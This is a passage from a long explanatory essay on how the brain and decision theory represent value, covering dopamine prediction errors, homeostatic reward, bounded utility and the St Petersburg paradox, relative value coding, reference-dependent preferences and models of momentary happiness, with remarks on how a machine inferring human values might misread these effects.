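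Saturation therefore does limit how well a neuron with fixed settings can discriminate between large rewards. Averaging relaxes the limit, as 25 neurons with independent noise would order 99 and 999 correctly more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Changing the settings can remove the problem altogether. Replace the 1 in the formula with an adjustable number s, so that the neuron fires at 100x/(s + x):

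| Reward | Rate when s = 1 | Rate when s = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 0.7 |
| 99 | 99 | 24.8 |
| 999 | 99.9 | 76.9 |

At s = 300 the neuron easily separates 99 from 999, although it can no longer separate 1 from 2. By adjusting s, it can discriminate well around any size of reward. But a rate of 50 now means a reward of 1 at one setting and 300 at the other, so the rest of the brain needs information about the setting to interpret the rate. Real value signals rescale in roughly this way, which makes them better evidence for relative preferences than for bounded ones.

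The values of a limited signal can also add up to an unlimited total if the signal encodes changes. If each improvement in someone's life causes a short burst of firing, no burst can exceed the neuron's maximum, but the bursts can add up to any amount, just as the errors in the juice example added up to the juice. A person's mood could then return to normal after each promotion while they still preferred the new job to the old one.

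A finite brain has only finitely many distinguishable states, so there is a largest value it can represent, but that value could be extremely high. A 16-bit code has 65,536 levels, and if each level stands for twice as much as the one below, starting from 1, the top level stands for a number with nearly 20,000 digits. The limited number of levels restricts how finely a brain can distinguish outcomes, but we can infer very little from it about where the brain's preferences level off.

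The argument needs a stronger second premise, which is that people choosing between gambles value each reward in proportion to the firing rate it produces. Two people whose neurons respond identically to every reward, with s = 1, could still choose differently. One chooses as if the firing rate were utility, and so prefers a sure reward of 99 to an even chance of a million or nothing, because the sure reward produces a firing rate of 99 and the gamble produces an average of about 50. The other chooses as if the reward itself were utility and takes the gamble, so only the first person has bounded preferences.

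### How dopamine tracks the utility of juice

To test whether dopamine responses follow utility in this way, Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, measured two monkeys' utility functions for between 0.1 and 1.2 ml of blackcurrant juice. They set the utility of 0.1 ml at 0 and that of 1.2 ml at 1, and offered a choice between a gamble with equal chances of those two amounts and a sure amount, which they adjusted until the monkey chose each option equally often. On one day this happened at 0.76 ml, which therefore had a utility of 0.5. They then used an equal-chance gamble between 0.1 and 0.76 ml to find the amount with a utility of 0.25, and further gambles to fill in the rest of the curve.

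Both curves were S-shaped. The monkeys took risks when the amounts were small and avoided them when the amounts were large. The curves also predicted what the monkeys would accept in place of 12 new gambles that weren't used to draw them.

Stauffer and colleagues then recorded from 83 dopamine neurons while the monkeys saw cues for three gambles: 0.1 or 0.4 ml of juice, 0.5 or 0.8 ml, and 0.9 or 1.2 ml. The neurons responded about twice as strongly to 0.8 ml as to 0.4 or 1.2 ml, although each of these wins was 0.15 ml above its gamble's average. Neurons that encoded error in millilitres should have responded equally to all three. The utility curves were steepest in the middle, so the responses followed *marginal utility*, the extra utility from a little more juice. In another 37 neurons, responses to unexpected juice increased with the amount, along a curve with nearly the same shape as the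 utility curve.

This is good evidence that dopamine errors use a scale close to the one that governs choice, at least for juice, but it does not show that utility has a ceiling. The largest amount on offer, 1.2 ml, was assigned a utility of 1, and Stauffer and colleagues note that utility was still rising there. A curve that flattens can also keep growing without limit. For example, the utility of x ml of juice could follow ln(1 + x)/ln(2.2) or 3.083x/(x + 2.5). Both curves rise from 0 at no juice to 1 at 1.2 ml, and between those points they differ by at most 0.003, far too little for an experiment like this to detect. But the second curve can never exceed 3.083, while the first passes that level at about 10.4 ml and keeps rising.

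The recordings even hint that a limit on the signal need not limit preferences. When a monkey got the smaller amount, its dopamine neurons fired less, but across the population the size of the dip did not significantly follow the utility curve. Stauffer and colleagues suggest that the neurons had little room to slow down, because they fire slowly at rest and their firing rate can't go below zero. If so, the monkeys' choices distinguished between losses that barely differed in this signal. The researchers mention that losses may instead have a different utility curve, which their method did not measure.

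### Thirst, hunger and set points

Satiety gives a better reason to expect a ceiling than saturation does. An animal that has drunk enough stops wanting water, even though its neurons could fire faster. Satiety does not seem to have caused the curvature in the juice experiment, because the monkeys' choices did not depend significantly on how much they had already drunk that day. Most animals would still eventually stop drinking if offered unlimited water.

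Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, build satiety into the reward term of reinforcement learning. They describe the body by a list of quantities, H, such as its temperature and glucose level. Each quantity hᵢ has a set point, h*ᵢ, which is its ideal level. An animal's *drive* is its distance from these set points:

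D(H) = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The constants n and m control how sharply drive rises as the body moves away from its set points. If an outcome changes the body by K, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose an animal is 10 units short of water and everything else is at its set point. With n = 4 and m = 2, its drive is the square of the shortfall, or 100. A drink of 4 units reduces the shortfall to 6 and the drive to 36, for a reward of 64. A second drink of the same size gives a reward of 32. The third gives no reward because it takes the animal from 2 units below the set point to 2 units above it, and the fourth gives a reward of −32. The reward for the same drink depends on the state of the body, and an excess of water produces the same drive as an equal shortfall.

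The total reward has a ceiling too. If the drive is D₀ at the start and D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on afterwards, the discounted sum of rewards is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

Drive cannot be negative, so the total can never exceed D₀, which is 100 for the thirsty animal. Keramati and Gutkin use the same equation to show that, when γ is below 1, an animal that maximises reward also minimises its discounted deviations from the set points. The formula sets no lower limit on the total, because deviations can grow indefinitely, though a real animal would die once they became large enough.

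The theory explains some behaviour that simpler accounts of need do not. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth but not a key that delivered it straight to the stomach, though water by either route made them stop drinking. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain estimates K from taste and smell, so water the animal cannot taste brings no reward even though it fills the deficit. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to salt, whose effect on dopamine depends on both taste and bodily need.

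Even for food, satiety limits reward imperfectly. To explain why animals overeat foods rich in fat, sugar or salt, Keramati and Gutkin add a constant T to the reward for palatability, and T doesn't depend on the animal's need. If T is 16 in the drinking example, the four drinks are worth 80, 48, 16 and −16, so the animal now takes the third drink and settles 2 units above its set point.

### From water to knowledge, justice and other people's lives

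Keramati and Gutkin limit their theory to rewards that the body has a system to regulate, and they leave social rewards and novelty for later work. They acknowledge that parents sometimes sacrifice their own physical stability for their offspring. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, go further and propose that people have set points for things like financial stability, moral worth and careers. For instance, a student who decides to become a lawyer might judge each step by how much closer it brings them to that goal, instead of estimating the total reward from every possible life.

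This may describe how people pursue many goals, but a goal with an end point is different from a limit on what someone cares about. An experiment Juechems and Summerfield describe shows the difference. Participants filled a virtual zoo with lions and elephants, and their pay depended on whichever animal they had fewer of. They tended to choose the scarcer animal, and activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how far each choice corrected the imbalance. But the payment rule made balance the best strategy, so the result does not show that people seek balance for its own sake. The rule also had no ceiling, since 20 of each animal paid more than 10 of each.

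Money raises the same difficulty. Juechems and Summerfield cite taxi drivers who went home once they had earned a fixed amount, even on busy days when they could have earned more. This daily target looks like a set point, but it resets each morning, and we can infer little from it about how much money a driver would like to have in total. Juechems and Summerfield accept that the desire for wealth doesn't always fade as people get richer, that people do some things purely because they enjoy them, and that nobody knows how the brain computes goals.

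The desire for knowledge only partly fits a set point. A mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem is true is satisfied once they find out, and a second proof may be worth little. But an answer usually raises new questions, and if the set point keeps moving, reaching it doesn't limit how much knowledge the mathematician wants overall. There is also no obvious amount of understanding beyond which having more is as bad as having less.

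Justice can have a natural end point, such as a year with no wrongful convictions. The penalty for overshooting does not apply here, because the number of wrongful convictions cannot fall below zero. More importantly, the theory measures the state of the choosing animal, whereas a wrongful conviction happens to someone else. A campaigner might grow tired after freeing three innocent prisoners and still think that freeing a fourth matters as much as freeing the first.

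The difference between how strongly people feel about an outcome and how much they value it is clearest when lives are at stake. A surgeon at the end of a long shift may feel less about the tenth patient than about the first, but would not conclude that the tenth patient's life is worth less. A machine that inferred the surgeon's values from this fading response would learn to save the first few patients and neglect the rest.

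Satiety also doesn't measure how much someone wants over a lifetime. A hiker who has just drunk two litres of water may not want another sip but will still fill a bottle for tomorrow. In the homeostatic formula, an animal that starts at its set point and stays there gets the same total score after a day as after twenty years, though most people would prefer the twenty years.

### The St Petersburg game

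There is a separate case for bounded utility that makes no claim about brains. It comes from a game that the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli first described in 1713. In the modern version, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third, and so on, doubling each time. The expected winnings are

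½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

This sum is infinite, so someone who values money in proportion to its quantity should pay any price to play, even though the chance of winning more than $4 is only a quarter.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes two replies to the paradox from a letter Gabriel Cramer wrote in 1728. He suggested that beyond a certain fortune, more money makes no difference. If that point is $16,777,216, the prize when heads first comes up on the 24th toss, the St. Petersburg game is worth $25, because the first 24 terms contribute $1 each and all the later terms together contribute $1 more. He also suggested that the value of money might be the square root of the amount, which keeps rising but more and more slowly. The game is then worth as much as a certain $5.83.

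The square root solves the problem only for these particular prizes. If the prizes are $4, $16, $64 and so on, their square roots are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the expected utility is infinite again. The economist Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that big enough prizes can recreate the problem for any utility function without a ceiling. A bounded utility function keeps the expected utility finite in every version of the game. Utility can still rise with every extra dollar without ever reaching the ceiling.

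Reluctance to pay for the game is poor evidence that people's utility is bounded. No real casino could pay the largest prizes. If the casino has $16,777,216, the game is worth only $25 even to someone who values every dollar equally, by the same arithmetic as before. People may also ignore very small probabilities, as the naturalist Buffon recommended in 1777.

The stronger argument for bounded utility is about consistency. Russell and Isaacs imagine Lin, who values each dollar equally and owns a ticket for the game. A stranger across town offers her $100 to swap it for a ticket that depends on a different coin, and the trip costs $50. The tickets are equally good, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's coin has already landed and his ticket is worth $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she refuses the swap and goes home $50 poorer.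 She would have refused whatever the stranger's ticket had paid, so she could have known before leaving that she would waste the money. If her utility were bounded, her own ticket would have a fixed worth, and some results would make the swap worthwhile.

The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of expected utility allow unbounded utility if every gamble has finitely many possible prizes, because the average utility is then always finite. They rule it out if we also apply them to gambles with infinitely many prizes and require a gamble that can only turn out better to count as better. A St Petersburg game with prizes in units of utility must then be better than a version that stops after N tosses, which has a utility of N. This holds for every N, so no number could be the utility of the full game. The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded that a rational person's utility must be bounded.

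Others would change the axioms. *Utility need not be bounded*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, revises the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms to allow outcomes of unlimited utility. Russell and Isaacs also think that consistency doesn't require a ceiling, only that there be no endless series of options in which each is at least twice as good as the last. Someone who ranks any extra chance of visiting an aquarium above any extra chance of visiting a park can meet this condition, although no ordinary utility function, bounded or unbounded, describes those preferences. Russell and Isaacs are not persuaded by the claim that bounded utility is psychologically realistic, because it is far from clear that real people have it and because decision theory should also cover people who don't.

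The main objection to a ceiling on utility is that it can make someone too cautious. Suppose the utility of saving x lives is x/(1 + x), and a rescuer can save 9,999 people for certain, for a utility of 0.9999. A second plan has a 99.98 per cent chance of saving far more people and otherwise saves nobody. Its expected utility is below 0.9998 however many people it would save, so the rescuer must reject it even if it would probably save a billion. If every life counts equally, the rescuer must give up saving the 9,999 for a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten billion, because that chance would save 10,000 lives on average.

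Beckstead and Thomas prove in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of how to value risky options must permit the excessive caution of the first rescuer, recommend the recklessness of the second, or allow someone to prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. An engineer who puts a ceiling on a learned utility function is therefore choosing how to trade certainty against very large stakes.

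## Relative coding of value and its effect on choice

The neuron with an adjustable setting could tell large rewards apart only because a given firing rate did not always correspond to the same reward size. Based on such signals, some writers argue that if the brain registers rewards only as differences from a reference level, it is hard to see how people could want any objective state of affairs.

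A green shirt looks much the same in a windowless room and in bright sunshine, although about a million times as much light reaches the eye outdoors. Cells in the retina compare the brightness of each patch of the scene with the average around it and pass on the difference, so the rest of the brain never receives the absolute amount. Ears, skin and tongue adjust in similar ways, as do neurons in some brain areas that track value. The argument from this evidence is that the brain cannot attach value to a quantity it never receives, so the everyday idea that people want particular states of the world is naive.

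Some choices seem to support this. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group could save 200 people for certain or take a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72 per cent took the certain option. Another group was offered the same programmes described in terms of deaths, so that either 400 people would die for certain or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die. In that group, 22 per cent took the certain option. The wording changed the reference point, and the majority choice changed with it.

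The usual reply is that people can value things they detect only indirectly. People can't sense their bank balance directly, but they care a great deal whether it is $2 or $2 million. They learn the balance by reading a statement, and the brightness of the paper makes no difference. The brain can also recover an absolute amount from a relative signal if it records the reference level, as with the adjustable neuron.

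The reply shows that a brain with relative signals can still want states of the world. Whether real brains track their reference levels well enough to choose accordingly is an empirical question that depends on how the coding works.

### Three formulas for relative value

The simplest kind of relative coding subtracts an expectation. If someone expects a reward of E and gets x, the signal is

x − E

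The temporal-difference error has this form. Range adaptation instead places a reward between the worst and best available in the current setting:

(x − min) / (max − min)

A reward of 8 scores 0.8 if rewards run from 0 to 10, and 0.08 if they run from 0 to 100.

*Divisive normalisation* divides each option's value by a total that includes the alternatives. The neuroscientist Paul Glimcher (2022), in *Efficiently irrational*, gives a general version:

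signalᵢ = xᵢ^α / (M + Σ wⱼxⱼ^α)

The sum covers all the options on offer, each weighted by w. M reflects the values the chooser has recently encountered, and α controls the shape of the curve. Suppose M is 10 and α and the weights are all 1. Two options worth 40 and 30 then produce signals of 0.5 and 0.375. Adding a third option worth 20 lowers these signals to 0.4 and 0.3. The gap between them shrinks from 0.125 to 0.1, so with the same neural noise, the chooser will pick the better option less reliably.

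All three formulas preserve the order of options that share a scale, because they subtract the same number from every option's value or divide every value by the same positive number. Order can change when a comparison combines values from different scales, which can happen within a single choice if each feature of an option has its own scale. The job-seeker in the first section changed jobs because the distant third job altered the scale for travel time but not the scale for pay. Glimcher notes that the basic version of divisive normalisation cannot produce such clear reversals, but versions with a separate scale for each feature can.

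How someone ranks rewards can also change if they remember each reward's relative value but forget the scale. A reward of 8 has a relative value of 0.8 where rewards range from 0 to 10, while a reward of 50 has a relative value of 0.5 where they range from 0 to 100. Someone who remembered only these relative values would later rank the 8 above the 50.

### Neurons that rescale and choices that stay the same

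In 2005 Philippe Tobler, Christopher Fiorillo and Wolfram Schultz reported that monkeys' dopamine neurons adapt to the rewards on offer. According to Schultz (2010), in *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, the neurons respond to the difference between a reward and its prediction, scaled by the standard deviation of the rewards, a measure of how widely they vary:

(x − E) / SD

In a gamble with equal chances of two amounts, the standard deviation is half the gap between them, and so is the distance from the average to the larger amount. Dividing that distance by the standard deviation therefore gives a win a score of 1, whatever the stakes. If the rescaling were complete, the signal would show that the monkey had won but not how much.

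The rescaling cannot have been complete in the juice gambles of Stauffer and colleagues, because the neurons responded about twice as strongly to the middle-sized win as to the other two. Complete rescaling would have made all three responses equal, whether the neurons encoded the juice's volume or its utility. The responses therefore retained some information about the absolute scale.

Even complete rescaling of the error need not make the learned value relative. *Dopamine Modulates Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum* explains the rescaling as a way to keep learning stable. An error of 5 is small when rewards usually vary by 20 but large when they usually vary by 1. People learn faster from errors when rewards vary less. But a forecast E that moves in proportion to (x − E)/SD stops moving, on average, only when E equals the average reward in its original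 units. Dividing by SD changes only how fast the forecast reaches that average.

A change in learning speed can look like a change in value. In *Punishments Enhance Reward Learning by Modulating Striatal Prediction Errors*, Carvalheiro, Queirazza and colleagues (2026) had 102 people learn by trial and error which of two symbols was more likely to win a point. People learned this better in blocks that also contained pairs of symbols that could lose them points. In a further 26 people, brain scans showed larger prediction-error signals for rewards in these mixed blocks. The behavioural data fitted a higher learning rate, and adding a parameter for how much each reward counts did not improve the fit. The results therefore do not require a change in value, such as losses lowering the reference point so that a win counts for more. However, the study cannot rule out such a change, because the added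 parameter was hard to estimate separately.

Context can also affect behaviour by changing what an animal gives up when it acts. Sutlief, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-reset interval timing drives patch foraging decisions through neural state transitions*, let mice drink at a port where water became rarer the longer they stayed. The mice could move at any time to another port, which gave four rewards in five seconds during some periods and four in ten seconds during others. When the other port was slow, dopamine responses to water at the first port were larger, and the mice stayed there longer. A mouse that valued every drop equally should also stay longer when the other port is slow, because it gives up less water by staying. An observer who inferred from the longer stays that the water had become worth more to the mice could therefore be wrong.

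The clearest evidence that relative coding can leave preferences unchanged comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes that helps animals compare goods. When monkeys choose between two juices, some neurons there represent the value of one of the juices. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that the firing of these neurons rises linearly with value, with a slope inversely proportional to the range of values available. If the value of apple juice ranges from 0 to 10 during a session and the value of grape juice from 0 to 5, apple juice worth 5 produces half the maximum signal and grape juice worth 4 produces 80 per cent of it. A monkey that only compared the two signals would choose the grape juice, which it likes less.

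Real monkeys avoid this mistake. Their preferences stayed the same when the experimenters changed the ranges. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* concludes that the decision circuit corrects for the adaptation. In the example, multiplying each signal by its range would recover the values of 5 and 4. *Partial adaptation to the value range in the macaque orbitofrontal cortex* (Conen and Padoa-Schioppa, 2019) also found that the neurons adjust only partly to the range. In rats, *Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards* reports a pattern consistent with adaptive coding in only about 15 per cent of neurons.

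### When people carry values from one setting to another

The monkeys were choosing between juices whose current ranges they knew well. People do worse when they learn about options in separate settings and later compare them from memory. Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, taught 60 people about symbols shown in four fixed pairs. One pair offered wins of €1 and another wins of 10 cents. In both, the better symbol won 75 per cent of the time and the worse symbol 25 per cent. In the other two pairs, people could lose €1 or 10 cents, and the better symbol lost less often. The researchers then showed people every possible pair of symbols and asked which symbol had the higher value, without telling them whether they were right.

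The better 10-cent symbol earned an average of 7.5 cents, and the worse €1 symbol earned 25 cents. Yet people chose the 7.5-cent symbol in 71 per cent of the comparisons that included it, and the 25-cent symbol in only 41 per cent. They also preferred the 7.5-cent symbol when choosing directly between the two. Reference points had a similar effect. The better symbol from the 10-cent loss pair lost an average of 2.5 cents, but people chose it more often than a symbol that earned an average of 2.5 cents (56 per cent against 42 per cent).

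Bavard and colleagues could explain these choices best with a learner that mixes relative and absolute reward:

R = ωR(relative) + (1 − ω)R(absolute)

The relative reward is 1 for the better of the two outcomes in a pair and 0 for the worse. The absolute reward is the amount in euros. The weight ω on the relative reward averaged about 0.5 in the final test, so a 10-cent win counts as 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and a €1 win counts as 1. The better 10-cent symbol therefore has a learned value of 0.75 × 0.55, or about 0.41, while the worse €1 symbol has a learned value of 0.25. This learner ranks the two symbols correctly only if ω is below about 0.26.

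A utility curve that flattens as sums get larger could explain people's choices during learning, but not in the final test. The relative component seems to develop with experience. A purely absolute model predicted choices better in the first 40 trials of a session, and a purely relative model predicted them better in the last 40. People with a higher ω did better on the 10-cent pairs during learning, when they only needed to know which symbol in the pair was better, but they did worse in the final test.

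Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri (2021), in *Two sides of the same coin*, studied the effect further with a design that Anlló, Bavard and colleagues (2023), in *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD*, later repeated with 561 people in 11 countries. Here the symbols could only win points, and people always saw what both symbols in a pair would have paid:

| Chance and prize | Average points | Average after range adaptation |
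|---|---|---|
| 75% chance of 10 | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| 25% chance of 10 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 75% chance of 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 25% chance of 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When people later chose between the symbols worth 2.5 and 0.75 points, they picked the better one only 33 per cent of the time, which earned them less than guessing would have. The rate was below half in every country.

Rats make a similar error. *Humans and Rats* (Bordeaux Neurocampus, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lachlan Ferguson, Magdalena Soukupova and colleagues trained rats and people on two fixed pairs of images, A with B and C with D. B was the worse image in its pair, and C was the better image in the other. Both species later preferred C to B, although B had been rewarded more often.

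Researchers disagree about the mechanism. Glimcher favours divisive normalisation, but *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* varied both the number of options and the range of rewards, and the results fitted range adaptation and contradicted the divisive formula. The model that best explained the choices of Ferguson and colleagues' rats and people compares each outcome with the average reward in its setting. Two other explanations do without a rescaled value signal:

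- People may reward themselves for reaching a goal. Someone who is trying to pick the better symbol in each pair succeeds just as much when the prize is 10 cents as when it is €1. In one dataset that *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* analyses, a model of this kind best described an estimated 50 per cent of people, and range adaptation best described 39 per cent.
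- People may simply repeat themselves. They choose the better symbol in each pair many times during training, and the repetition could make them more likely to choose it later. *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* develops this explanation and applies it to six earlier datasets, including the two from Bavard and colleagues' 2018 study.

If repetition explains much of the effect, the final choices contain less information about value of any kind, relative or absolute.

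### Efficient coding

Glimcher argues that such errors are a side effect of using limited neurons well. Greater precision takes more energy. The brain already uses about 400 of the 2,000 kilocalories a person eats in a day, and Glimcher estimates that a brain with ten times the precision would need another 3,600. A person with such a brain would make fewer mistakes but would have to find almost three times as much food.

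A brain with limited precision should be most precise about the rewards it is likely to meet. If most rewards in some environment are worth about 15, a neuron's firing rate should rise steeply around 15 and change little elsewhere. In Glimcher's illustration, when such a neuron fires at half its maximum rate, the reward must lie between 13 and 17. For an equally noisy neuron whose rate rises evenly across all possible rewards, the reward could lie anywhere from 20 to 43. When the environment changes, the range over which the firing rate rises steeply has to shift, and until it does the chooser will misjudge values.

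In an experiment that shows this delay, hungry people named the most they would pay for each of 30 snacks. They then made 300 bids on either their ten favourites or their ten least favourites, before bidding on all 30 again. Those who had been bidding on their least favourites now offered about 10 per cent more than before, and those who had been bidding on their favourites offered less. The effect wore off over about 45 bids. Glimcher suggests avoiding such inconsistencies by waiting until the chooser has adapted to the new range, which would also be good advice for anyone collecting ratings.

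Noise can explain the shape of value functions too. In *Optimal utility and probability functions for agents with finite computational precision*, Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues calculated which distortions would earn a chooser with a noisy brain the most money. Suppose all sums lie between 0 and 1 and the chooser takes their square roots. The difference between 0.01 and 0.04 grows from 0.03 to 0.1, so noise is less likely to hide it. The difference between 0.81 and 1 shrinks from 0.19 to 0.1 but is still fairly easy to detect. In experiments with 200 people, the distortions in their choices resembled the best ones for their level of noise. A curve inferred from someone's choices may therefore reflect how their brain copes with noise as well as how much they care about additional money.

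Efficient coding explains why relative signals would be useful in so many species. Glimcher's further conclusion, that people are really maximising long-run average value as precisely as is worthwhile, is harder to establish. Glimcher acknowledges that nobody yet knows how efficiently the brain represents value, and studies have produced conflicting results on how much an unattractive third option disturbs a choice between two good ones. An evolutionary explanation of a distortion also cannot show whether the person would want a machine to copy it.

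### A preference or a mistake

In Bavard and colleagues' final test, people were trying to identify the symbol with the higher value, so choosing 7.5 cents over 25 cents was a mistake by their own standard. People who better understood that the symbols came in fixed pairs tended to have a higher ω, so carelessness does not seem to explain the mistake.

After the learning task, Anlló and colleagues had the same people choose between lotteries with the chances and prizes written out. People chose a 25 per cent chance of 10 points over a 75 per cent chance of 1 point, which has a lower average payoff, about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent when they had learned about the same lotteries from experience. Dislike of risk may explain many of the remaining choices, since people took a 25 per cent chance of 10 points over a certain 1 point only about half the time. Willingness to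 take risks also differed between countries, while the error in the learning task did not differ detectably.

This is good evidence that most of the reversal is a mistake about value. A stronger test would show people their two conflicting choices side by side and ask which one they stand by. A machine that treated the learned choices as preferences would infer that people prefer 0.75 points to 2.5. To avoid this, it could record where people learned about each option and estimate ω along with the values, or it could describe the options fully before asking people to choose.

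Neural recordings might offer another way to distinguish mistakes from preferences. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* points out that economists can infer the values behind choices only from the choices themselves, so it is circular to say that a choice went against the chooser's values. Neurons whose activity reliably follows value could provide an independent measure. But researchers identify those neurons by comparing their activity with choices, so mistakes in those choices can distort the measure.

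Other comparisons are part of what people want. A runner who hopes to win a race cares about the other runners' times and will still care after studying them. Someone who wants to earn more than a colleague may already know exactly what both of them earn. Information about the context does not change these preferences, whereas people chose the worse lottery much less often once they could read the chances and prizes. A value learner that removed every context effect would lose the runner's wish to win.

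### Expectations as the reference point

Reference dependence can also be part of a coherent account of what people want. In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2006), the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed that people compare outcomes with what they recently expected, but also care about the outcomes themselves:

u(c | r) = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r))

Here c is what the person gets and r is what they expected. The term m(c) is ordinary utility from consumption, and μ adds a feeling of gain or loss, which is usually stronger for losses, as in prospect theory.

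Suppose m is the amount in pounds, and μ adds 1 for each pound above the expected amount and subtracts 2 for each pound below it. An employee who expects a £100 bonus and gets it has a utility of 100. If the bonus is £80, the utility is 80 − 2 × 20 = 40. If the employee had expected £50, the same £80 would give 80 + 30 = 110. The expected £100 bonus produces no feeling of gain, but it is still worth 100, just as juice keeps its value to a monkey that predicted it. A formula with only μ would give the expected £100 a utility of zero, the same as expecting nothing and getting nothing.

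In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, people who are unsure what will happen compare each outcome with everything they might have got, weighted by its probability. Suppose someone expects an even chance of £100 or nothing, and losses count twice as much as gains. Winning is worth the £100 itself plus half of a £100 gain, for a total of 150. Losing brings half of a £100 loss, which counts double, for a total of −100. The average is 25, while a certain and fully expected £50 is worth 50, so uncertainty lowers the value of the prospect even for someone who knows the odds exactly.

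Expectations change choices in this model because losses count for more than gains. If both counted equally, a fixed expectation would only subtract the same amount from every option, as it did for the potter choosing between two teachers. This helps explain why Campos-Mercade and colleagues found a clear effect of expectations only after separating loss-averse from gain-seeking people.

Kőszegi and Rabin also require expectations to be realistic, so that people expect to do what they will in fact do. Suppose a pair of shoes is worth £100 to a shopper. If she expects to buy the shoes, she will feel going without them as a loss, and with the numbers above will pay up to £150 to avoid it. If she expects to go home without them, she will feel the price as a loss and will pay only up to about £67. At £120, she will therefore do whichever she expected to do. A machine with only her purchase records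 could not tell why she bought the shoes one week and refused them the next at the same price. With data on her expectations as well, it could explain both choices with a single value of £100.

The machine would still have to choose which behaviour to support. At £120, a shopper who expects to buy the shoes and does so has a utility of 100 − 120 = −20, while one who never expected to buy them and doesn't has a utility of 0. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest that people who can choose among realistic plans will choose the best one, which here is not to buy the shoes. But for a shopper who already expects the shoes, going home without them has a utility of 120 − 2 × 100 = −80. Buying them, at −20, is then the better choice, even though the shopper would have been better off never expecting them.

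## Momentary happiness and adaptation over years

Kőszegi and Rabin's formula adds a feeling of gain or loss to the utility of an outcome, but economists infer that feeling from choices. Psychologists can ask people how happy they are, every few minutes or over many years. Studies that ask every few minutes suggest that feelings depend partly on expectations. Studies that last years are harder to interpret, because people can change how they use a happiness scale as well as how they feel.

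### An equation for happiness from minute to minute

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, asked 26 people to gamble for small sums in a brain scanner. In each of 150 trials, a person chose between a certain amount and a gamble. After every two or three trials, they moved a slider to answer the question "How happy are you right now?", which gave a score from 0 to 100. The researchers fitted this equation to each person's ratings:

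Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPEⱼ

The sums run over every trial j up to the current one, t. CR is the certain reward, if the person chose it. If they chose the gamble, EV is its average payoff and RPE is the prediction error, the amount they won minus that average. The baseline is w₀, and the other weights give the effect of each pound. The forgetting factor γ determines how quickly past events stop mattering. It averaged 0.61, so £1 received five trials ago had 8 per cent of the effect of £1 received just now.

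Suppose someone's weights are 4 points per pound for a certain reward, 3 for a gamble's average payoff, and 6 for the prediction error, which is the actual payoff minus that average. A certain £1 raises their happiness by 4 points. A gamble with equal chances of £2 and nothing has an average payoff of £1, so winning raises their happiness by 3 + 6 = 9 points, and losing changes it by 3 − 6 = −3 points. If the gamble instead offers equal chances of £2 and £1, the average is £1.50, and winning the same £2 adds only 4.5 + 3 = 7.5 points.

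The equation explained an average of 47 per cent of the variation in each person's ratings. All three weights were positive on average, and the weight on prediction errors was larger than the weight on average payoffs. The pattern held for 22 people who could see their total earnings throughout, so people were probably not just reporting how much they thought they had won. It also held for 21 people who did not always learn the result of a gamble. A gamble with a higher average payoff made them happier even when they never saw the result. A smartphone version with 18,420 players gave similar weights. A preregistered replication in 2021 mostly confirmed the findings, according to *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* added a gradual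 drift in mood to the equation and again found a larger weight on prediction errors than on average payoffs in four datasets.

During the scanner experiment, people's money grew from £20 to an average of £28.51, but their happiness did not rise. It averaged 60 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference that could easily be chance. Rutledge and colleagues conclude that momentary happiness depends on whether things are going better than expected, not on how well they are going.

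The equation supports a weaker conclusion. A guaranteed reward involves no surprise, yet it makes people happier. For a gamble that pays R, the last two terms, with the weights above, add up to 3EV + 6(R − EV) = 6R − 3EV, so expectations cancel only half of the effect of the reward. The equation also implies that a steady income has a lasting effect. Someone who received a guaranteed £1 on every trial would stay about 10 points above their baseline, and someone who received £2 would stay twice as far above it. In the experiment, total earnings grew but the rate of earning did not, so people had no lasting improvement to get used to. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that expectations would catch up with such an improvement. This may well be true, but their task did not test it.

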